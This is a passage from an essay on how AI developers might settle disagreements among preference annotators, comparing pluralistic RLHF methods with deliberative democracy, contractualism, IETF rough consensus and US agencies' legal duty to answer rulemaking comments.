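Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm infers annotators' groups from their choices. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. A single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, worse than a coin toss, when the majority was ten times larger. Max-min training produced answers that beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. For standard training on the 10-to-1 data, the figures were 55% and 45%. The minority gained without the majority losing, but GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and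 judged the answers, and the comparison covered only 50 prompts.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for proportional training, which gives each answer a probability that reflects how many people like it best. Comparisons only set an upper limit on that number. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A in every contest, so A's share of the vote in its worst head-to-head result is the cap on how many people like it best. The algorithm makes each answer's probability proportional to its cap. With only A and B, the caps are 80% and 20%, and the probabilities match people's preferences exactly. If we add an answer C that everybody ranks second, its cap is 20% even though it is nobody's favourite. The caps now total 120%, and the model answers A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. The method also limits manipulation, since a group of 20% could never raise its favourite's probability above 60% by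 misreporting its preferences.

Personalised training does best in the table because users don't have to share an answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that if 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, the developer should give each user the kind they prefer. It can do this by storing a numerical profile of each user, training a small add-on to the model, or placing earlier conversations in the prompt. This approach is hard to fault for matters of style. For anything riskier, Gârbacea concedes dangers such as filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, and would keep safety limits for everyone. Annotators disagree about where those limits should lie, so the developer still has to settle some disputes for all users.

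### Who picks the groups and the seats

Under max-min training, the result depends heavily on who counts as a group. If ten groups each wanted a different answer and saw no value in the others' answers, each would get its way a tenth of the time, even if one of them contained 90% of the population. Jury learning has a similar problem with allocating seats. One well-meaning developer could reasonably give the religious group two seats and another could give it four, and in the example above their juries would reach opposite verdicts on the joke.

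The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study mostly had respectable reasons for the jurors they chose. Thirteen wanted diversity or fairness, and seven considered whether a group had relevant experience. But three considered how they expected a group to rate the comments, which comes close to choosing jurors for their votes. Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that affected people can object, much as parties to a US trial can challenge the improper removal of a juror. Publication would make a bad choice easier to spot, but people who disagree about the joke will probably also disagree about who should be on the jury.

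*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how they agree with one another, so no one has to choose which traits to group them by. On several datasets, this predicted labels better than majority voting or a separate model for each annotator, but someone still has to decide how much each cluster should count.

Developers can choose jurors only by traits they have recorded. The traits Gordon and colleagues list for their dataset include whether religion is important to an annotator, but not which religion, so the dataset could not supply the jurors the joke calls for. The researchers also had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because too few annotators fitted them. Recruiting more members of targeted groups would help, but it means asking people to read abuse about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say that anyone who does this should at least offer proper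 pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

### Whether a group speaks with one voice

Members of the same group disagree a great deal. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers. Agreement about toxicity within six groups, defined by gender, politics and ethnicity, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

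Gordon and colleagues' results are similar. Their full model had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.81 when it was given only an annotator's groups and 0.90 for the conventional classifier, so group membership alone delivered less than a third of the improvement. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, knowing whether annotators thought toxic posts were a problem was about as useful for predicting their ratings as knowing their race. Jury learning allows for this by modelling individuals and showing how much a group's members differ. But a developer who allocates jury seats by race or gender is still relying on average differences that do little to predict any one juror's ratings.

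Minority groups do not always want stricter standards. In Ali and colleagues' data, Black participants rated the same answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than White participants did. Giving Black annotators a larger share of the votes could therefore make a model's standards for those qualities more lenient.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score of the models' answers by 0.035. How they handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 from the untrained model's level, compared with 0.158 for majority labels. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, so the advantage didn't come only from having more data. A developer worried about minorities might therefore do well to stop discarding their votes before deciding whether to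 give them more weight. However, lower toxicity is only a rough measure of whether a model serves a minority well.

### The joke and the painkiller

The two objectors' votes would each have to count more than 3.5 times as much as each of the other votes to reverse the 7–2 verdict on the joke. If members and non-members each got half the total weight, the vote would be tied. The exact weight is hard to justify, but there is a good case for some extra weight. The developer can state the reason before anyone votes and apply it to jokes about other groups too.

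This works less well if the two members disagree, as the low agreement within groups suggests they often would. Their heavier votes would then cancel out. An objection from a member who misunderstood the punchline would also count as much as one from a member who recognised an old slander in it.

The painkiller case is harder for this position, because the annotator who noticed the liver risk doesn't speak for any group. The people most affected are users who drink, but putting drinkers on the jury wouldn't help if they don't know about the danger. An algorithm that looks for groups in these nine votes would put her with the annotator who disliked the tone, since both chose B. A model with proportional training would show the warning to two users in nine. A model with personalised training would show it to users with preferences like hers, who are probably the most likely to know about the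 risk already.

Filling most of a jury's seats with pharmacists would help only if the model could predict that they would notice the omission. If the annotator who raised the warning were the only one likely to notice, she would hold at most one of the twelve seats, and taking the median of 100 juries would reduce her influence further.

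## The case for letting reasons decide

The annotator who noticed the liver risk wouldn't need extra votes if the other eight had to answer her. They would have to show that reply A does mention the risk, or that the risk is too small to matter, and they couldn't do either. The idea that a group must answer objections, however few people raise them, comes from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory which holds that collective decisions should rest on an exchange of reasons among equals. Its central argument has four steps:

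1. A collective decision binds people who opposed it.
2. The group owes those people a justification that they could accept as free and equal members.
3. The number of people on the winning side is not such a justification.
4. So the group has to answer the dissenters' objections.

*Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen, 1989) holds that an outcome is legitimate only if people could all agree to it freely, as equals, and on the strength of reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly considers norms valid if everyone they affect could agree to them in rational discourse. The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that counting existing preferences can't make a decision legitimate. People seldom have complete preferences before they deliberate, and they form many of them while listening to others, so an early count measures opinions that voters might soon give up. For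 Manin, a decision is legitimate because everyone took part in deliberating about it, whether or not it matches what they wanted beforehand.

Pettit (2001) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that someone who loses a vote on bare preferences has nothing to challenge, because the winners haven't claimed anything that could be false. If the winners have to give reasons, she can dispute those reasons or show that they don't support the decision. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* opens with the US invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush's administration felt it had to justify to Americans and the rest of the world. Its main justification, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was false, and critics could hold the administration to that claim because it had committed itself to a reason.

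Defenders of counting will dispute the third step. They can tell the losers that everybody had an equal say, and that May proved no other rule for two options meets his conditions of fairness. This is a decent justification when the dispute is about tone. But it would be the same whichever side had won, so it is a poor reply to somebody who has pointed out a mistake. It also won't satisfy a user who damages his liver by following the friendlier answer that seven of nine annotators preferred.

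A developer owes a justification for its chatbot's behavior to the users and other people it affects, rather than to the annotators. Annotators don't live with the labels they produce, so their objections matter mainly as evidence of what those people could object to. Users can switch chatbots more easily than citizens can leave a country, so this argument is weaker on matters of style. But switching doesn't help people who never chose the chatbot, such as members of a religious group it jokes about.

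### Majority verdicts without majority reasons

Suppose the instructions tell three annotators to approve an answer if it is both accurate and respectful, and otherwise to reject it.

| | Accurate? | Respectful? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer fails if the developer counts verdicts but passes if the developer counts judgements on the two criteria. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where the majority's findings can be inconsistent even when each judge's are consistent. For example, two of three judges might find that a valid contract existed and two might find that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only one might find him liable.

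With more criteria, even a unanimous vote can conflict with the majority's view on every criterion. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The premises are that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three vote against the device, although two of the three accept each premise.

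A better voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that a rule can't guarantee a consistent group view if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all voters alike and settles every question the same way. Counting verdicts respects what individuals conclude, but the group may contradict itself. The group stays consistent if judgements on the criteria are counted instead, though it may then adopt a conclusion that most members reject. If three annotators judged both criteria by tossing coins, the two methods would give different results in 6 of the 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%.

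Pettit favours voting on the criteria when a group can agree on them. Arguing with a group is of little use if its verdict doesn't follow from its majority's beliefs, because refuting one of those beliefs may leave the verdict unchanged. He accepts that a large electorate will seldom agree on criteria, but a promotions committee usually gets them from outside. Annotators are more like the committee. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would want as users.

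The choice between the methods also affects accuracy. Suppose nine annotators each judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If an answer is both accurate and respectful, each annotator has a 49% chance of judging both criteria correctly and approving it. A majority vote on overall verdicts then approves the answer about 48% of the time. With separate votes on each criterion, each wins a majority 90% of the time, so the answer passes about 81% of the time. But if the answer is respectful and inaccurate, voting on overall verdicts correctly rejects it 98% of the time, against 91% for separate votes. Voting on each criterion therefore accepts many more good answers but also a few more bad ones, which makes it the worse choice if the bad ones are dangerous.

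Pettit discusses a court case that shows this weakness. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, so voting on each ground separately would deny a retrial that two of the three judges think the law requires. The annotators in the table are in the same position, since two of them each see a different serious fault. Pettit replies that the group could revise one of its votes, treat the two grounds as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if everyone rejects it. The last option is close to letting one person's objection stand until somebody answers it.

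Separate votes alone wouldn't keep the liver warning from being outvoted. If eight of the nine annotators don't know about the risk, the group will find reply A safe by eight votes to one. Someone has to show those eight the reason for the warning, or check it.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

Deliberative theorists say that objections need answers, but a developer also has to know when an objection outweighs the reasons on the other side. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a method in 1998 with his version of contractualism, the view that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any individual would have against it with the strongest complaint any individual would have against the alternatives,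 without adding up different people's complaints.

In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident has trapped a man in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him at once, rescuers must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. However many people are watching, no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the rescuers should switch off the transmitter.

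The same reasoning favours the liver warning, because reply A may harm a user's health while reply B is only a little less friendly. This holds whether seven annotators prefer A or seven thousand do. The complaints about tone are about equally strong on both sides, and Scanlon lets numbers decide such cases. If a rescuer could save either one stranger or two from the same harm, ignoring the numbers would mean the extra person's life made no difference. So a contractualist can accept the majority's view of the tone and reject its view of the warning.

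Scanlon's test differs from the max-min training described earlier, which gives extra influence to whichever group is least satisfied. A group could be very dissatisfied for a bad reason, and Scanlon's test would discount its complaint. But the result then depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. Someone demeaned by a joke has a stronger complaint than someone who misses a laugh. The seven annotators who approved of the joke would say that it doesn't demean anyone, and comparing complaints can't settle whether it does.

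Contractualists also disagree about how to treat risk. Suppose that leaving out some warning would badly hurt one user in a million. Some would consider the full complaint of the person who gets hurt, which would justify nearly every warning and fill the chatbot's answers with them. Others would multiply the harm by its probability, so that each user's complaint is tiny and may not outweigh the nuisance of reading the warning. The painkiller case is easier, because the user has said that he has been drinking and one sentence takes almost no effort to read.

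### Contractualism as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, rather than maximise combined preferences. In the version they find most promising, a developer must justify those standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. In their example, most users surveyed say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The model would pass a simple count, but a contractualist might give the copyright holders a veto, because respecting people includes taking their claims to their own work seriously.

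Part of the case is practical. Only an unusually selfless developer would build a system that served humanity's combined preferences, but companies with competing interests can agree to rules that benefit them all. The public can also debate a short list of principles more easily than the details of training.

The parties may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that they can use different systems where a system hardly affects outsiders, and that people are more likely to agree on principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible, but agreeing on principles may only postpone the dispute. All nine annotators could accept the principle that a chatbot shouldn't demean religious groups and still split 7–2 on the joke.

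They also suggest following norms that people would agree to hypothetically, which avoids much of the work of real negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a related proposal that an AI system with limited time and computing power should approximate the agreement the affected people would reach, using less demanding methods suited to the situation. By that logic, a majority vote might be good enough for disputes about tone, and the developer could save closer examination for serious objections. But hypothetical agreement loses some of the deliberative argument's appeal. A developer who has never heard of the liver risk could sincerely believe that everyone would agree to reply A, and only an actual objection would show otherwise.

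### How internet engineers close an argument

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions by rough consensus, which requires neither unanimity nor a vote. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the group must address all objections but need not accommodate them all. For example, an engineer might object that a proposed protocol is clumsier than an alternative. The others can agree but reply that they have already tested similar code, so switching would be riskier. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the objection and has good grounds for going ahead, the work proceeds despite it. The chair owes the engineer an explanation, and she can appeal.

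A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with option A invites complaints from anyone who slightly prefers B. Resnick recommends asking whether anybody can't live with A, and why. This is meant to separate a choice that some people find unappealing from one that has a serious fault.

Resnick gives two cases to show how little the numbers matter. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, even if all hundred repeat that the document is ready. In the second, a colleague argues for a more elegant algorithm, and a handful of experts explain why they prefer a proven one. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly from his own company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no answer. She may then declare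 rough consensus for the proven algorithm, even though about five people favour it and a hundred oppose it.

The nine painkiller annotators could follow the same rule. The group could answer the complaint about tone by saying that most users seem to like friendliness, and the objector would probably admit that she can tolerate it. Nobody has an answer to the point about the liver, so it would remain open whether the vote was 7–2 or 700–2. US government agencies have a similar legal duty to respond to important objections when they make regulations.

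Rough consensus is harder to maintain than these cases suggest. Resnick wrote the document because IETF groups were increasingly settling questions by what amounted to votes, and he offered it as principles for discussion, without changing any official procedure. He concedes that the case of five against a hundred would be extremely hard to sort out on appeal. Unlike annotators, engineers can also spend months on a question, consult written requirements and test a design by running it. The method carries over to the liver warning because it is enough like an engineering fault. For the joke, there may be no agreed requirement that a chair could use to check either side's answer.

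### When the disagreement survives

Sensible people can hear the same arguments and still disagree, because they weigh them differently or have had different experiences. Supporters of deliberation generally accept this. Cohen writes that even ideal conditions don't guarantee reasons that convince everyone, and that when no such reasons emerge, deliberation ends in some form of majority rule. Pettit defines deliberative democracy partly by a group's ability to decide without unanimity. Critics conclude that deliberation only delays counting votes.

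Delaying the vote can still change what people vote on. If the nine annotators discuss the painkiller replies first, most of them will probably learn about the liver risk and switch to B. Any later vote could be about a friendlier version of B, which can reasonably be settled by counting votes.

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can also make the final vote work better, even if nobody's favourite changes. Suppose the annotators are choosing between a reply with no warning, one with a single sentence of warning and one with a full page. Before talking, they might judge the replies by unrelated features, and their majorities could form a cycle like the one described earlier. Discussion might persuade them that the main issue is how much warning to give, even if they still disagree about the right amount. The replies can then be ordered from least to most warning,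 and each annotator likes a reply less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. If an odd number of annotators all rank the replies this way, majorities can't cycle, and the middle annotator's favourite beats every other reply.

This is a good reply to the charge that deliberation is pointless if it ends in a vote, but it depends on discussion having that effect, and some disputes involve several issues that can't be arranged along a single line. Accepting the reply also means conceding a lot to the defenders of counting, because although reasons can remove mistakes and clarify the choice, a group that still disagrees needs an aggregation rule. The earlier arguments about equal votes and affected groups then apply to the remaining disagreement.

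### Who does well in an argument

A click counts the same whether or not the person who makes it is eloquent. The American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in her 1997 article *Against Deliberation* that exchanges of reasons lack this protection. Some people are better at stating their views in the calm, general terms that others recognise as reasonable, and some get a hearing more easily whatever they say. She pointed to research on juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more. Those who lose out are often the people who already have the least power. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly argued that ranking formal argument above other ways of communicating undervalues people who explain an injustice by telling a story about it.

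For example, one of the two annotators who objected to the joke might write that children shouted the punchline at her on the way to school. An adjudicator looking for a general principle could dismiss this as an anecdote, although it is evidence of how the joke affects people. The adjudicator could then favor a polished paragraph about the value of satire from an annotator who approves of the joke. Annotators who work in a second language would face the same disadvantage on every item.

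Deliberative theorists know that real discussions are unequal. In a passage quoted by a reader under the blog post *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen writes that he and Habermas both assume away inequalities of power in their models in order to describe an ideal. The reader doubts that anyone can correct for power in practice. He thinks it would be wrong to tilt the procedure against powerful people when they are right, so we would have to decide who is right before using the procedure meant to decide it.

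That goes too far, because some corrections don't favour any conclusion. A developer can hide annotators' identities from one another, accept personal testimony, let people write in their own language and pay for the time it takes. Clumsy wording also matters less when other people can check the point, as they can with the liver risk. Sanders's criticism is stronger when the annotator's words are the only evidence, as they may be for the joke. Extra votes for the affected group might then protect its members better than an argument would.

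### Agreement as a goal

The best-known attempt to automate deliberation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can agree on. Palomo Hernández describes how it works in *Towards Automating Deliberation*. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how much each participant would agree with them. The participants rank the drafts, and the system combines the rankings to pick a winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system revises it and holds another round of ranking.

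The participants never speak to one another, and Palomo Hernández objects that the design overrates agreement and reduces people to producing and scoring opinions. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. According to Zaghouani's summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe thinks the designers misread Habermas, who did not want people to steer discussion towards consensus. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas himself told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

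A system that looks for the most widely endorsed statement will include an unpopular objection only if doing so wins more support, so it is closer to counting than a name taken from Habermas suggests. People can also agree for bad reasons. Resnick warns chairs about dissenters who give in because they are tired, and about pairs of objectors who each drop a valid complaint in exchange for the other's silence. Both leave a fault in the design that nobody is discussing any more, so he holds that a group must deal with a serious technical objection even if the person who raised it has left.

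The criticism of consensus applies much less to methods that keep track of unanswered objections than to methods that reward agreement. Zaghouani proposes a system that tracks objections, though so far it is only a design. Participants could challenge any passage in a group statement that misrepresents them, explaining why in up to 100 words. Each person could make three challenges per round, and people from small groups could make more. In an invented example, 12 of 200 participants care mainly about disabled people's access to transport, and one of them gets a vague clause about "inclusive design" rewritten. But Zaghouani suggests that the group should have to reconsider a whole statement only if at least 20% of participants demand it. The twelve would fall well short of that, and so would one annotator out of nine.

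## How government agencies must answer objections without counting them

If one person among thousands points out a serious flaw in a proposed US federal regulation, the agency has to answer, and a court can suspend or strike down the rule if it doesn't. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have worked under this duty for about fifty years, so there is a long record of what happens when officials must respond to reasons regardless of how many people give them.

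### Notice, comment and response

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) describes the usual three-step procedure for issuing a rule with the force of law. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, invites comments from anyone interested, and includes a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose when it issues the final version.

These steps come from section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. In the National Archives' text, subsection (c) lets people submit "written data, views, or arguments" and requires "consideration of the relevant matter presented". It doesn't mention replying, so on a literal reading an official could study every comment and reject them all without explaining why.

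Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that judges long filled that gap by treating silence about an important comment as a sign that the agency had acted arbitrarily, which is a ground for striking down a rule. In *Mortgage Bankers*, the Supreme Court made responding a step in the procedure itself, saying that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". This was a passing remark in a case about something else, and in the same opinion the Court told lower courts not to invent procedures that the Act doesn't contain. Levin still thinks the duty is sound, because having to reply ensures that officials consider what people send them. Appeal courts have since relied on it without hesitation.

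The agency owes its answer to the public. It can answer a point once, however many people made it, and often doesn't say who they were. Someone who challenges the rule in court can rely on an objection that somebody else raised. But a commenter whom the agency ignored probably can't sue over that alone, because she must also show that the rule threatens her with concrete harm. The law therefore protects the reason more than the person who gave it, much as internet engineers must deal with a technical fault even after the person who found it has left.

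### A cement test and a smoked fish

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent a national standard back to the EPA on the strength of one engineer's calculation. The agency had limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material fed into the kiln. It relied partly on a test at a Pennsylvania plant that had recorded 0.202 pounds, but it released the details only after issuing the rule. A cement company then gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed emission controls.

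Striker found that the reported figures for gas flow and raw material couldn't both be right. Cement's raw material gives off carbon dioxide in a known proportion when heated, so the amount of gas can be used to calculate how much material went in. The reported gas flow implied about 22 tons an hour, but the test report listed 44. Because raw material is easier to measure, Striker trusted that figure and concluded that the true gas flow was about double the reported one. That would also double the dust, to about 0.404 pounds, which would be over the limit that the plant was supposed to show was achievable.

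The court had already sent the case back to the EPA once so that the agency could consider this analysis, but the EPA added it to the file without comment. The judges admitted they were "not competent to decide" whether Striker was right. They sent the case back again for an answer because, if he was right, the test would no longer support the limit.

The D.C. Circuit did not treat every fault this way. The cement makers also complained that a tester had poured liquid from one run into a beaker from another. The court held that a comment has to show why such a mistake might have affected the result, and that agencies needn't answer comments that don't meet this "threshold requirement of materiality".

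A court can enforce this duty even against a safety rule. *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (Second Circuit, 1977) concerned a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule meant to prevent botulism from smoked fish. The rule required producers to heat every fish to at least 180°F for 30 minutes, or 150°F if they used more salt. Nova Scotia, which smoked whitefish, commented that high temperatures would "completely destroy the product" for some species. A federal fisheries bureau suggested that nitrite and salt could make lower temperatures safe, a method the FDA had already accepted for another fish, chub. The FDA replied in general terms that its requirements were the safest known, but it didn't address the nitrite suggestion or say whether producers could still make whitefish fit to sell. The court held the rule invalid as applied to the company.

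So an annotator who thinks a chatbot's warnings make its answers useless is owed a reply as much as the one who noticed the missing liver warning. The duty to reply applies equally to objections for and against caution, and to both sides of any other dispute.

### Which comments need an answer

Levin takes the usual test from several appeals court decisions. A comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require changing the rule. When the EPA regulated polluted water from mines, for example, some commenters pointed out that there were few inactive mines. The court found this irrelevant because the issue was whether water from those mines was likely to be contaminated.

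Agencies can also ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. But if a comment is significant, it isn't enough for the agency to say that it considered everything it received.

The second half of the test works well for an alleged mistake like the one Striker found, because a judge can suppose that the commenter is right and see whether the rule would have to change. It is less helpful for disagreements about values, because almost any rule would have to change if the agency adopted its opponents' values. Levin thinks that outside the clear cases judges are really assessing how persuasive the comment is. He rejects a looser test, whether the comment might have changed the agency's mind, because a court could hardly ever rule that out. He would instead ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment.

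### Two courts and one letter

Judges can disagree about whether a particular comment is significant enough to require an answer. One example concerns conservation easements, in which a landowner gives a charity a permanent right to prevent development and claims a tax deduction for the gift. The Eleventh Circuit's *Hewitt v. Commissioner of IRS* (2021) explains a 1986 Treasury regulation that applies if a court later ends the easement and the owner sells the land. The charity must receive at least a share of the proceeds equal to the easement's share of the land's value at the time of the gift.

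Suppose the land was worth $1 million and the easement $400,000, so the charity's share is 40%. The owner later builds a house that adds $500,000, and the land sells for $1.5 million. On the tax authority's reading, the charity gets 40% of the whole price, or $600,000. David and Tammy Hewitt, who owned land in Alabama, had signed a deed that excluded the value of later improvements, which in this example would leave the charity only $400,000. The tax authority refused them about $2.7 million in deductions because of that clause.

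While Treasury was preparing the regulation, the New York Landmarks Conservancy warned that the formula could have unforeseeable consequences and discourage donors. Treasury received about 90 comments on the proposed regulations, 13 of which dealt directly with this provision, according to a taxpayer's court filing in Tax Notes. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, Treasury said it had considered all comments, but the Eleventh Circuit found no record that it had considered the significant ones about the formula. The court therefore held Treasury's interpretation invalid.

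In *Oakbrook* (2022), the Sixth Circuit read the same letter and upheld the regulation. It found that the Conservancy had expressed general concerns without connecting them to the formula, which "left Treasury to guess" what the problem was. One of its judges agreed with the Eleventh Circuit about the comment but would have ruled against the landowner on other grounds. The U.S. Tax Court had originally upheld the regulation too, but it followed the Eleventh Circuit in *Valley Park Ranch, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), a dispute over a $14.8 million deduction for 46 acres in Oklahoma.

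Levin finds it hard to say which appeal court had the better argument. The courts differed mainly over how hard an agency must work to understand what a commenter means. A generous reading protects people who express a good point poorly, which would answer part of Sanders's objection that deliberation favours the articulate. But it also makes officials guess at the point of every vague complaint, which a strict reading avoids.

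### One comment in *Ohio v. EPA*

In 2024 the Supreme Court divided over whether the EPA had adequately answered an objection. The agency had proposed a plan to control air pollution that drifts from 23 states into their neighbours, and legal disputes then reduced the 23 states to 12. Industry groups argued that they had warned the EPA that a plan covering fewer states might no longer be cost-effective. Five justices suspended the plan because they thought its opponents would probably win their case, since the agency had not given a reasoned reply to the warning.

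Justice Amy Coney Barrett and three colleagues dissented. According to Levin, they argued that only one comment in a very large set of filings had raised this objection, that the comment was ambiguous at best, and that the EPA's alleged error had probably not changed its decision. Under the usual test, one clear comment would have been enough, so their stronger arguments were that the comment was ambiguous and that the error probably had no effect.

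Critics of the ruling thought the court had used a fairly minor gap in an explanation to block a needed regulation. The ruling also shows that a duty to give reasons doesn't do away with voting. The number of people behind the objection didn't settle the case, but the justices still decided by five votes to four whether the EPA had answered it.

### Benefits and costs

Supporters of the duty to answer objections expect it to improve decisions. Officials start with incomplete information and untested assumptions, and the public may know something they don't. An official who has to write a reply will find it harder to skip an awkward point. The reply also gives courts and the public something definite to check. The duty also reflects the idea that people who lose out under a rule are entitled to an explanation, which resembles the deliberative argument that the losers of a vote deserve a justification.

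The duty to answer objections also focuses agencies on the issues that matter in a particular case. In 2011 the House of Representatives passed a bill, which never became law, that would have made agencies discuss a fixed list of considerations for every rule. The American Bar Association's administrative law section replied that this was unnecessary, because commenters have every incentive to raise the important issues and agencies prepare for their comments. Likewise, a developer's annotation checklist could cover liver damage only if someone had already thought of it.

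The evidence for these benefits is mostly legal experience. Levin reports a near consensus among administrative lawyers that the duty is worthwhile, but he cites no comparison of rules made with and without it.

The most obvious drawback is delay, since agencies must do more work before issuing a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-funded groups make this worse by bombarding agencies with comments for strategic advantage. Judges who don't know the subject may also overrate weak objections or favour the ones that suit their own views. Levin thinks these problems are tolerable, largely because courts require agencies to answer only significant comments.

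Another legal scholar, Jonathan Weinberg, supports the duty to answer objections but doubts that it gives citizens an equal voice. Officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants. Ignoring the number of supporters removes the advantage of a large group, but not that of anyone who can afford experts and lawyers to find objections. Striker's analysis reached the court because a cement company had commissioned it.

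### Whether the number of comments should matter

Some proposed rules attract so many comments that the process looks like a referendum. Law professor Nina Mendelson gives examples in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, published in The Regulatory Review. More than 4 million people or organisations, at least on paper, commented on the EPA's Clean Power Plan in 2014, and the 2017 net neutrality proceeding drew over 20 million comments. Some comments in high-profile cases are fake or machine-written. Critics add that many genuine comments only express a preference, and that rulemaking is not a popular vote.

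Mendelson agrees that agencies can't decide by counting, because the law requires them to weigh factors besides public opinion. But the Act invites "views" as well as data and arguments, and many regulations involve values. For example, officials have to balance recreation against mining on public land and consider how much nearby accessible bathrooms matter to wheelchair users' dignity. Many similar comments can alert them to a perspective they have overlooked or to a group that will resist the rule. She also thinks it matters who is commenting, such as someone with a prosthetic leg responding to a disability regulation.

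A large number of comments making the same request can also be a sign of a widespread mistake. During the Clinton administration, many people wrote to the Department of Transportation asking to be allowed to switch off their cars' airbags, often because of largely unfounded fears. The department responded to the volume of comments by holding focus groups, and decided that a public information campaign would be safer than letting people switch airbags off freely.

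That seems a sensible role for numbers when the dispute is about facts. They should have more influence on questions of taste or values, but comments are a poor measure of opinion because people choose whether to write, so even twenty million could come from an unrepresentative part of the public. Nine annotators are a small sample, and the developer's recruitment may have skewed it, but they don't judge only the items they feel strongly about. Their 7–2 preference for a friendly tone may therefore be better evidence of what users like than a much larger number of comments.

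### Adapting the procedure to annotation

A developer could use a similar procedure for disputed labels. The version below is a hypothetical adaptation, invented here to make the comparison concrete:

1. Publish the guideline and a provisional verdict. When annotators split, the developer shows them the instruction that applies and the label it intends to use.
2. Collect rationales. Any annotator can object to the provisional label and explain why.
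3. Apply the threshold. An adjudicator asks whether each objection is relevant to the guideline and whether the label would have to change if the objection were correct.
4. Answer in writing. The adjudicator either changes the label or explains why a significant objection fails. One answer can cover everyone who made the same point.
5. Allow review. A second person checks that the answer deals with the objection, and returns the case if it doesn't. She doesn't replace the adjudicator's judgement with her own.

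The threshold would save a lot of work. A set of 100,000 preference comparisons can be expected to produce 24,000 to 39,000 disputes, and answering them all at ten minutes each would take 4,000 to 6,500 hours. If an adjudicator instead spent one minute screening each dispute, and one in ten then needed a ten-minute answer, the total would be 800 to 1,300 hours. Reviews and the annotators' writing time would add to that.

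A provisional verdict may be hard to change. Agencies sometimes issue an urgent rule first and take comments afterwards. Levin quotes the legal scholars Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson, who argue that agencies become less willing to change a rule the further they have gone with it. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping disputed items out of training until it has answered the objections. It could also hide the vote count, because a lone dissenter might give up if she learned that eight people disagreed with her.

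### The painkiller replies under this procedure

Suppose the guideline tells annotators to prefer safe, accurate and pleasant replies, with safety first. The provisional label is A, and the two dissenters object in writing, one to A's tone and the other to the missing liver warning.

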